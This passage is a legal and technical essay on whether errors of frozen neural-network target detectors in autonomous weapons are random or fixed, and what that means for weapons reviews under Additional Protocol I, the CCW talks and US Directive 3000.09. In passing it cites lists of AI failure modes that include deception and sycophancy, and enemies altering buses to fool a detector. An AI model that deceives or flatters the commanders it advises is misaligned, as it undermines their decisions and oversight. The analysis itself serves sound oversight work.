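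Their example of non-determinism that isn't stochastic comes from PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. When it prepares a training run, it chooses how to carry out the calculations fastest on that computer. Nobody can be sure that these choices follow a probability distribution, so conclusions based on one may be wrong. (Auto-tuning can cause similar variation when a finished network runs, as the tests on GPUs showed.)

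Cooper, Frankle and De Sa also write that machine learning is "fundamentally stochastic in nature". Their example shows that they mean the training process. A developer writes a program that trains models to predict credit scores, and runs it many times on different subsets of the data. Each run produces a slightly different model. The models' predicted scores for one applicant form a spread, which may overlap with the spread for another applicant. In that case, some of the models distinguish between the two applicants and others don't.

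In this example, the output varies from one model to another, and someone who hasn't yet chosen a model can't predict it. Once the developer has picked one, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa write, "we have locked in a deterministic score" for each applicant. A replay on the chosen model would reproduce that score every time.

The same reasoning applies to a weapon. Suppose a developer trains 20 detectors on the same data, and six mark a long bus as a target. If the developer picks one detector at random, there is a 30% chance that it will make this error. But if the developer installs that detector in 1,000 drones and gives them all an identical image of the bus, either all of them will mark it as a target or none will. A commander who hears only that the detector is "stochastic, with a 30% error rate on long buses" might expect about 300 drones to get it wrong.

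Randomness in training still matters to a reviewer. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa describe experiments by Qian and colleagues, who repeatedly trained models with the same procedure, data and software seed. Measures of the models' fairness varied by up to 12.6%, and in some cases one model met American legal thresholds while another failed them. A supplier that retrains a detector with the same program and data therefore can't assume the new detector will behave like the approved one. A reviewer also has reason to ask how many models the supplier trained and how it chose among them.

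Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr use the same phrase for the mathematics behind a model's predictions. So the phrase can refer to how developers make a model or to the form of its answers. Neither meaning implies that a frozen detector will give a different answer when it receives the same image again.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

"Deterministic" has two common meanings, which is part of the trouble. In a single paragraph, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa describe deterministic code both as code that specifies what to do when certain conditions hold and as code that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Most ordinary programs fit both descriptions. A frozen network fits only the second, because it always gives the same output for the same input but nobody wrote a rule for what counts as a tank.

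They also write that machine learning code "does not execute if/then rules". That is true in the sense that matters to lawyers, since a detector has no line of code such as "if it has a turret, then it is a tank". But the arithmetic contains if/then steps, such as the max(0, …) rule. Nobody chose these steps to express a concept such as "turret", so reading them doesn't reveal how the detector will classify a bus.

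An engineer who calls a weapon "non-deterministic" may therefore mean only that nobody specified its behaviour in advance. Edwards Air Force Base may have meant this by "non-deterministic artificial intelligence" in its account of the AI dogfights. If a sentence still makes sense with "not fully specified" in place of "non-deterministic", that sentence is weak evidence of randomness, and the reader should ask for the replay results.

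### Confusing frozen systems with systems that keep learning

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn diplomats about "grokking", which they describe as systems that "learn and adapt in unforeseen ways". They also describe weapons that adapt to complex environments in ways their designers didn't anticipate.

In machine learning, "grokking" is when a network in training first memorises its training examples while still doing badly on others, then, after much more training, starts to get the others right too, sometimes suddenly. This requires the weights to change, so a frozen network can't grok on the battlefield. Grokking could surprise the developers, but it would happen before they froze the network and tested it.

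Colijn and Podar's paper discusses at least three separate problems under the heading of unpredictability.

| Problem | Do the weights change in use? | Replay of an old recording from the same starting state | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: the world changes but the model doesn't | No | Same output as before | Tests on new images, then perhaps retraining |
| Self-adaptation: the system alters itself in use | Yes | The output may change | Freezing the weights, or new tests after each change |
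| Opacity: nobody can follow how the system reaches its answers | Not necessarily | Same output if the network is frozen and deterministic | A wider search for errors, and perhaps better tools for reading networks |

Their account of drift fits a frozen network well. They say drift happens when "the world changes, and the model is not re-trained", and one of their examples is a change of military uniform. If an army adopts a new uniform, the detector still gives the same outputs for old pictures. A replay test on those pictures would therefore show nothing wrong, even though the detector might now miss every soldier.

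However, the paper concludes that these weapons "can evolve in ways that exceed the scope of existing frameworks". This is true only of weapons that learn in use. A government that accepted the argument might ban learning after deployment and think it had dealt with the problem, but the ban would do nothing about drift and might delay the retraining that could correct the drift.

Colijn and Podar's best argument is that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure", and it doesn't depend on adaptation. The testers never thought of trying a long bus, and the detector surprised people even though it had learned nothing after the test.

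### Confusing "unexplained" with "unpredictable"

Legal writers often treat an unexplained system as an unpredictable one. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets if nobody can explain its outcome. He then restates the question for a process whose outcome "cannot be predicted".

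Being able to explain how a system works is different from being able to predict its output. If a random number is added to the hand-worked detector's score, someone can explain every step but still can't predict what the detector will do with a particular bus. Nobody may be able to explain the answer a frozen network with millions of weights gives for a picture, but anyone with a copy of the network can find out what that answer will be by running the picture through it.

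Boothby's next question is more exact. He worries that a system could pass its tests by reaching right answers for the wrong reasons, and later "apply the same logic to reach disastrously wrong output", as the hand-worked detector did with the long bus. The phrase "the same logic" describes a fixed error that doesn't involve chance.

Boothby also wants testers to check whether a system will reliably alert its operator when it isn't working as designed. Such an alert is useful for a broken camera or corrupted software, but it wouldn't help with the long bus, because the detector did the arithmetic it was built to do. Boothby acknowledges that a system performing as designed can still do its task incorrectly.

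He is probably too pessimistic about learning from AI mistakes when he suggests that people can identify and understand human errors but that it may be impossible to find out what went wrong in an AI process. If the weapon recorded its input, investigators can replay a frozen network's error, which they can't do with a tired gunner's.

### Explanations that are still mostly guesses

Other likely causes of the confusion are harder to document. One is that test results are reported as rates. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa observe that legal writing about error rates treats machine learning "in stochastic terms". They also cite the legal scholar evelyn douek, who calls for a move "from an individualistic approach to a probabilistic one". These examples suggest a link between rates and talk of probability, but they come from civilian law. Trumbull's figure of one school bus in ten could lead a reader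 to think that the drone chooses at random, but he doesn't claim that it does.

Many people have seen a chatbot give two different answers to the same question, which may also explain why some newer texts call machine learning random, but it can't explain the older ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than three years after the ICRC wrote that a system may respond differently to the same situation, and a few weeks after Cooper, Frankle and De Sa published their paper.

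Chatbots may now have more influence on how policy texts describe military AI. Boothby's list of reasons why a military AI system might fail includes deception and "sycophancy", which usually means telling users what they want to hear. That makes sense for a language model that advises a commander, and Boothby does cover decision-support systems. But sycophancy doesn't apply to a detector that only draws boxes around vehicles, so testers shouldn't apply the whole list to every weapon.

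Public debate has also linked chatbots with autonomous weapons. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) describes a dispute shortly before the UN talks of March 2026, in which the US government pressed Anthropic to change the terms of use for its language model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". His remark is about reliability and doesn't show that anyone confused a chatbot's random word choice with a detector's errors.

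Diplomats sometimes choose vague words because they are easier to agree on, though this may not explain why policy texts call machine learning random or probabilistic. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of a conference in Geneva in November 2026, when states were trying to agree on a mandate for new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes decisions by consensus. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument", "negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. According to the CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the result left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

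Those changes concerned the form of the negotiations and how binding the result would be, so they don't show that anyone chose "unpredictable" because it was vague. The negotiators' working text on the weapons is clearer on this point than much of the commentary.

### Texts that avoid the confusion

The 2025 *Rolling text* of the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) prohibits using such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires. It doesn't contain the words "random", "stochastic", "probabilistic" or "unpredictable".

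Its wording answers two of the four questions: what must be anticipated (the effects of an attack) and by whom ("those responsible for their use"). The rule doesn't need to answer the other two, about the component and the replay, because it applies whether the surprise comes from the camera, the network or chance. The text also has a separate measure to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through "real-time machine learning", so it distinguishes frozen systems from those that learn in use.

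The group's draft report of July 2026 kept the prohibition and added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Listing predictability and reliability separately is useful because a detector known to get every long bus wrong is predictable but unreliable. In September the group adopted a report that Løvold calls "heavily watered-down".

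American test policy also avoids calling machine learning random. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises the rule that testers must ensure autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against adversaries who adapt. A fully deterministic weapon can fail this standard, even though one with some random scatter can meet it if the scatter matches the forecast. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebooks for testers list untested scenarios, sensitivity to small changes in input and "black box" components as sources of unpredictability. All of these leave people not knowing what a system will do, even if it is deterministic.

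*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) most clearly states the difference between deterministic and predictable behaviour. It defines predictability as how far someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This depends on whether people can foresee an outcome when they deploy the system, not on whether the outcome follows logically from how the system works. A frozen detector's mistake about a bus follows logically from its weights but may still surprise everyone. Unwanted outcomes can also be "formally correct", so even a system with no design errors can surprise people.

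They recommend the ALARP safety principle, under which developers reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. This principle suits a frozen network whose behaviour is not fully known, because each new test can reveal more of it and developers can decide how much more testing is worthwhile. They also recommend assessing people and AI as a team, which makes sense because whether an outcome is foreseeable depends partly on what the operators know.

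Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (UNIDIR, 2020) divides unpredictability into three types. Technical unpredictability concerns whether a system will perform as well as it did in tests. Operational unpredictability concerns the individual actions it will take on a mission. Outcome unpredictability concerns the effects of using it. A drone that never mistakes a bus for a tank can still be operationally unpredictable, because its commander doesn't know which tank it will find first or where.

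This division helps a reader identify what varies, which vague uses of "unpredictable" leave out. The reader still needs the replay question, because any of the three types can come from chance or from ignorance. For example, a detector might do worse than in its tests because the camera has become noisy, or because nobody tested it on the kind of vehicle now in view.

In a later statement about his work on data problems, quoted by UNIDIR, Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He also calls them "known unknowns", meaning that people know failures will happen but not which ones. This correctly describes people's ignorance, but not every failure is unforeseeable. If an ordinary search would have found the mistake about long buses, the testers could have foreseen it.

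### Whether a commander needs to know the source

Writing "unpredictable" without further detail is defensible. When a commander is deciding whether to launch a drone, a 10% chance that it will attack a school bus puts the children in the same danger whether the error is random or fixed. On this view, only engineers need to distinguish chance from ignorance.

This is right for a single launch against a single vehicle, if the commander can't learn anything more beforehand. Some precautions also work equally well in both cases. For example, keeping buses out of the area protects them whatever would cause a drone to attack one. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded.

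The defence is weaker when the commander launches many drones. In the earlier example, fifty identical drones receive the same image of a bus and make five errors on average, whether the errors are random or fixed. But if the commander considers more than ten wrong attacks a disaster, the chance of disaster is about 1% with random errors and 10% with fixed ones.

It also fails if the commander has time to check. Suppose a reconnaissance photograph shows a bus parked near the target. If errors are random, running the photograph through a copy of the network once reveals almost nothing, and the risk stays at 10%. If they are fixed, the run shows what the network does with that picture. The drone's camera will capture the bus from a different angle, so the commander should try several photographs, but ten minutes of checking could prevent the attack.

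The source of the errors matters most after the first mistake. Suppose the drone misreads 10% of all views of buses, and has just misread one. The risk that it will misread the same bus on another, independent pass depends on how its errors are spread. If it misreads a tenth of the views of every bus, the risk is still 10%. If it misreads half the views of one bus in five, the risk is 50%, because this bus must be one of those affected. If it misreads every view of one bus in ten, the risk is 100%. A commander who knows only that the weapon is "unpredictable" cannot tell which figure applies, and may send a second drone past the same bus.

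## Writing the finding into a weapons review or a rule

The law of war binds both the commander who sends a second drone past the same bus and the state that approved the drone. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 states parties. Article 36 covers the approval of new weapons, Article 51 indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57 precautions. None mentions randomness or machine learning, so reviewers must work out what a test finding means under each.

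### What the three articles require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) recommends that a reviewer who finds only some uses unlawful attach restrictions to the weapon. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The United States and Israel haven't joined the Protocol but review weapons anyway, the United States as a matter of policy.

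If a detector's errors are random, the reviewer mainly needs to know the error rate and where that rate would cause too much harm. If the errors are fixed, using the weapon may be unlawful only in very narrow circumstances, such as near one kind of bus, and the reviewer cannot write a restriction for those circumstances until someone discovers the error. The reviewer can still limit approval to the surroundings, light and terrain in which testers have tried the weapon.

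Article 51(4) covers three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A gun with a wide scatter may be lawful against a camp in the desert but unlawful against one house in a town. Random errors are similar to scatter because they put every bus in the area at risk. By contrast, a detector that always misreads one kind of bus could be lawful in any town without such buses. How the treaty applies to undiscovered errors is open to argument, because "cannot be directed" describes the weapon rather than anyone's knowledge of it.

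Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive harm. Nathan Wood explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a standard called the Rendulic Rule that comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. A repeatable error arguably makes more precautions feasible, because staff can run pictures of local vehicles through a copy of the network before the attack.

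| Rule | Random error, rate known | Fixed error, undiscovered | Fixed error, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Restrict use to places where the rate is tolerable | Approve only for conditions that testers have tried | Bar use near the vehicles it misreads |
| Article 51(4) | Depends on how many civilians the errors could reach | Depends partly on what attackers should have found | Use among those vehicles may be indiscriminate |
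| Article 57 | Keep civilians out of the area or choose another weapon | Run pictures of local vehicles first | Avoid those vehicles, or count attacks on them as expected harm |

### A detector that misreads one type of bus

Suppose a state buys a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles. Its frozen detector misclassifies every articulated bus (a long bus with a flexible joint in the middle) as an armoured vehicle, but classifies every other bus correctly. One local bus in 50 is articulated, so the detector's error rate on local buses is 2%. A second drone instead has a random fault that gives it a 2% chance of attacking a bus on each pass.

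Before anyone discovers the first drone's error, its reviewer might see a report of tests on 50 randomly chosen local buses. There is a 36% chance that none was articulated, so that the report shows no errors. With 200 buses, the chance falls to 2%. But the reviewer doesn't have to rely on a random sample, because the local bus company can supply a list of its vehicles. Articulated buses are common in many cities, and testing a few dozen pictures of them would take minutes. The state would therefore find it hard to argue that this error was unforeseeable.

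It would have a better case if the detector failed only on articulated buses with a ladder on the roof in low winter sun. No treaty specifies how many combinations a reviewer must try, so the answer probably depends on how common the combination is, how much harm an error would do, and how easily testers could have found the failure. Buchan also mentions enemies who alter a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. A reasonable reviewer should expect such alterations and order a search for them, but can't be expected to find every pattern an enemy might paint.

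The reviewer may have had months and a copy of the network, while the commander had ten minutes and a data sheet giving 98% accuracy on buses. So it seems a commander can act lawfully on that information even though the state failed in its duty under Article 36. A state that buys the drone from abroad has the same duty. Buchan quotes Red Cross guidance that a buyer can't simply rely on the manufacturer's or another state's view of a weapon's legality. The buyer can fairly easily do its own check of a frozen network by running the same file on pictures from the places where it expects to fight.

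Then the first drone attacks an articulated bus. Investigators replay the recording and get the same error every time. They try 50 photographs of other articulated buses, and the detector marks all of them as armoured vehicles. Commanders can now forecast much better what will happen with the next ten buses, assuming one pass over each.

| Next ten buses | Random fault | Fixed error |
|---|---|---|
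| Drawn at random from the whole area | 18% chance of at least one attack | 18% chance of at least one attack |
| All articulated | 18% chance of at least one attack | Ten attacks |
| None articulated | 18% chance of at least one attack | No attacks |

A commander who has seen these results and keeps flying the drone over a route with articulated buses can no longer call the next attack on one an accident. Expected civilian harm now includes the passengers of every such bus the drone is likely to meet. A restriction would be a small burden, so flying without one would be very hard to reconcile with Article 57. Lawyers could also argue that such an attack is indiscriminate, since the drone can't tell a military target from a bus on that route. In a criminal case, the replay would be evidence of what the commander knew.

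One incident changes much less if the fault is random. The commander already expected about one attack in 50 passes, and if using the weapon at that rate was lawful before the incident, it probably still is. Investigators can check whether the true rate is higher than 2%, but they have no reason to single out articulated buses, so any restriction has to cover all buses.

The supplier might fix the first drone by retraining its detector. Buchan would require a new legal review after a "material" change, such as converting software that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks an enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count. Retraining can alter the detector's answer to any image, so it is a material change, though a supplier might argue otherwise because the detector still does the same job. The December 2025 working text from the UN talks (the GGE on LAWS) has more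 useful wording, which covers any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

### How much a reviewer can demand of an opaque system

Reviewers seldom know as much about a detector as the investigators did after the bus attack. Buchan warns that a neural network's excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement" if there is no technical explanation of why it succeeds. That is a fair warning, but a frozen detector that labels 1,000 pictures correctly would label the same pictures correctly again, so any luck was in the choice of pictures. A reviewer can examine that choice without a theory of how the network works.

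Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to refuse approval. Buchan gives an example of a workable condition. An armed autonomous vehicle distinguishes people accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it is accurate.

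This suits frozen networks well as long as testers have found the conditions that matter. Speed and weather are easy to put on a checklist, but a detector may also be sensitive to something no soldier would think of, such as the exact angle of a parked truck. Commanders can't apply a condition they can't observe or control, so the reviewer then needs a wider one that keeps the weapon away from civilian trucks altogether.

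In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers find that humanitarian law doesn't regulate opaque AI directly. But they argue that when a lack of transparency leaves people unable to foresee or explain what a system does, they may be unable to carry out their legal duties, so using a fully opaque system could violate the law. They urge states to make systems interpretable during development.

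Their argument is strongest when the buyer has no access to the network inside the weapon. A state with a copy of the frozen network and good recordings can test the network on new pictures and reproduce an error afterwards. It still won't be able to explain the error in terms of features such as wheels and turrets, but Articles 51 and 57 are about attacks and their effects, so a reliable account of which vehicles the weapon will attack may be enough. A reviewer should therefore insist on access to the network, even if nobody can explain it.

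### A ban in advance or a judgement for each mission

Since 2021 the ICRC has called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. Its proposed ban covers weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. This would include a weapon with a frozen detector if its users can't say which vehicles it will attack where they plan to use it. A weapon with random scatter might be allowed if its users know how wide the scatter is. Because the ban applies to effects, a weapon that contains an unexplained network could also be allowed, for example if it attacked only ships in an area that civilians had left.

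"Sufficiently" is hard to apply, and the ICRC's critics can reasonably object that a reviewer has no way of telling whether 1,000 test pictures, or a million, are sufficient. The ICRC's other proposals don't settle this. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. Those limits would reduce the number of situations in which a weapon can go wrong, but they wouldn't protect a bus that the detector misclassifies as a tank.

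Wood thinks critics of autonomous weapons misplace the problem, because the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, mainly regulates attacks rather than weapons. A system therefore needs to be "predictable enough for a particular mission". Wood acknowledges that these systems run "sometimes deterministically, sometimes with a stochastic spread", and holds that less predictable ones will have fewer lawful uses.

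Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can drop a bomb that kills everyone, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The drone is known to mistake mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians, mostly cleaners and secretaries. Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, so the bomb would be lawful if there were no alternative. But he concludes that the law requires the attacker to use the drone, because it is expected to kill fewer civilians.

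Someone might object that the drone aims at the cleaners, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the drone isn't an agent, so it can't attack anyone in the legal sense. The attacker directs the drone at the command centre, as with the bomb, and a bomb can't distinguish cleaners from soldiers at all.

This is a good argument about known errors, but it depends on the attacker knowing about the mops. Suppose the drone also mistakes reflective vests for combat dress, a fixed error that nobody has discovered, and 30 builders are working in the command centre that day. The estimate of three to five deaths would then be badly wrong, and the attacker would have no reason to doubt it. The reply to the objection is also less convincing for a drone that searches a whole district for tanks, because the attacker hasn't chosen a particular building or vehicle at launch.

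When a weapon's errors are known, judging each mission separately seems better than a general ban, since the same drone may be the safest choice in one place and unacceptable in another. The case for a rule set in advance is stronger for undiscovered errors, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't make up for testers' failure to look for them months earlier.

### The wording in the UN talks and the US directive

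The UN talks have gone back and forth on whether to include predictability in their working text. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the elements in the text at the time. By January 2026 the text no longer included them, and Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants in a consultation wanted them back. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. The July draft included all four terms again.

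The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the automatic transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, describes risk-reduction measures that depend on being able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Anyone drafting a national rule should therefore quote the adopted report rather than an earlier text.

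States also disagree about how much the agreed wording adds. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards. The definition of the weapon is also open to argument. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the adopted definition covers weapons and components "operating together" and drops the earlier requirement that they be functionally integrated. In a network of sensors and launchers, the combination that carries out an attack may change from one mission to the next. This matters for fixed errors because a detector tested with one camera may receive quite different images when used with another.

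Jurist reports that opposition from states including the United States and Russia kept the review conference in November 2026 from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The group of experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide its legal form afterwards.

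US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and it requires realistic testing. "Probability" can cover fixed errors as well as random ones, since both have a failure rate.

| Wording | Random errors | Fixed but undiscovered errors |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal: ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Covered, unless a known rate counts as sufficient prediction | Covered, but "sufficiently" leaves the amount of testing open |
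| UN working text, December 2025: ban use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Covered, unless users know the rate and can limit the harm | Covered in principle, but users may wrongly believe that they have anticipated the effects |
| US directive: weapons must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" | Covered, if tests show how often errors occur | Covered, but a test may miss the error if it leaves out the vehicle concerned |

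All three can cover both kinds of error because they concern what people can anticipate, not how the software works. They are weak on evidence, since a state that tested its drone only on minibuses could sincerely report that it anticipates the drone's effects. The working text of the GGE on LAWS only recommended testing and realistic simulations, though it included a duty to have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. It encouraged states to share how they conduct reviews, but did not encourage them to warn other users of the same weapon about an error, even though those users' copies have the same fault.

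A drafter could close part of the gap with a clause like this:

> Before using an autonomous weapon, a State shall test the installed version on the kinds of civilian objects it expects in the area. It shall tell the commander which kinds the weapon misidentifies and which kinds nobody has tested. After an unexpected attack, the State shall suspend use in similar circumstances until investigators have replayed the recorded inputs. If they reproduce an error, the State shall warn other known users of the same version about it.

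Armed forces would probably resist the last duty, because publishing an error would show adversaries how to deceive the weapon. They might accept a confidential warning through the supplier.

### Sentences for a review

A typical summary might read, "The system is 98% accurate but may behave unpredictably in complex environments." A commander can't do much with that. The following versions use invented figures. The first is for a frozen targeting model:

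> Testers restarted the weapon's computer 300 times and replayed the same 200 recordings each time. Detector version 4.2 gave the same output for each recording every time. They then varied heading, height and light for 40 types of local vehicle, and the detector marked articulated buses as armoured vehicles in 48 of 50 views. Nobody has tested it on double-decker buses, in snow or after dark, so its behaviour in those cases is unknown. Commanders may use it only by day, without snow, and where no articulated or double-decker buses run.

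For a control model, the reviewer also has to describe the flights. Two hundred clean runs don't prove that a limit always holds. If the model broke the limit in one run in 67 on average, testers would still see 200 clean runs about one time in 20.

> Testers replayed 50 recordings of sensor readings from their saved starting states, and the controller repeated every command. They then simulated 200 approaches, varying the starting position by up to a metre and the heading by up to a tenth of a degree. Paths ended up as much as 40 metres apart, so the exact path of a flight is unknown beforehand. All 200 stayed inside the assigned area, but the rate of leaving it could still be as high as 1.5% in these conditions and is unknown in strong wind.

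If the replay shows real randomness, the review should give its source and the rates:

> Testers replayed one saved image of a bus 1,000 times, and the detector marked it as a target 21 times. The results stopped varying when they switched off a random step in the software. When they left that step on and varied the type of bus and the light, the detector marked buses as targets between 1% and 3% of the time. The rate for other vehicles is unknown. Commanders should treat every bus as at risk on every pass.

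After an incident, the review needs an amendment that commanders can act on the same day:

> Investigators replayed the recording of the attack 50 times, and version 4.2 marked the bus as an armoured vehicle every time. It made the same error in pictures of 30 other articulated buses, even when they varied the colour, heading and distance. They do not yet know whether the error extends to lorries with trailers. Until they do, nobody may use version 4.2 where articulated buses or lorries with trailers are likely to be present.
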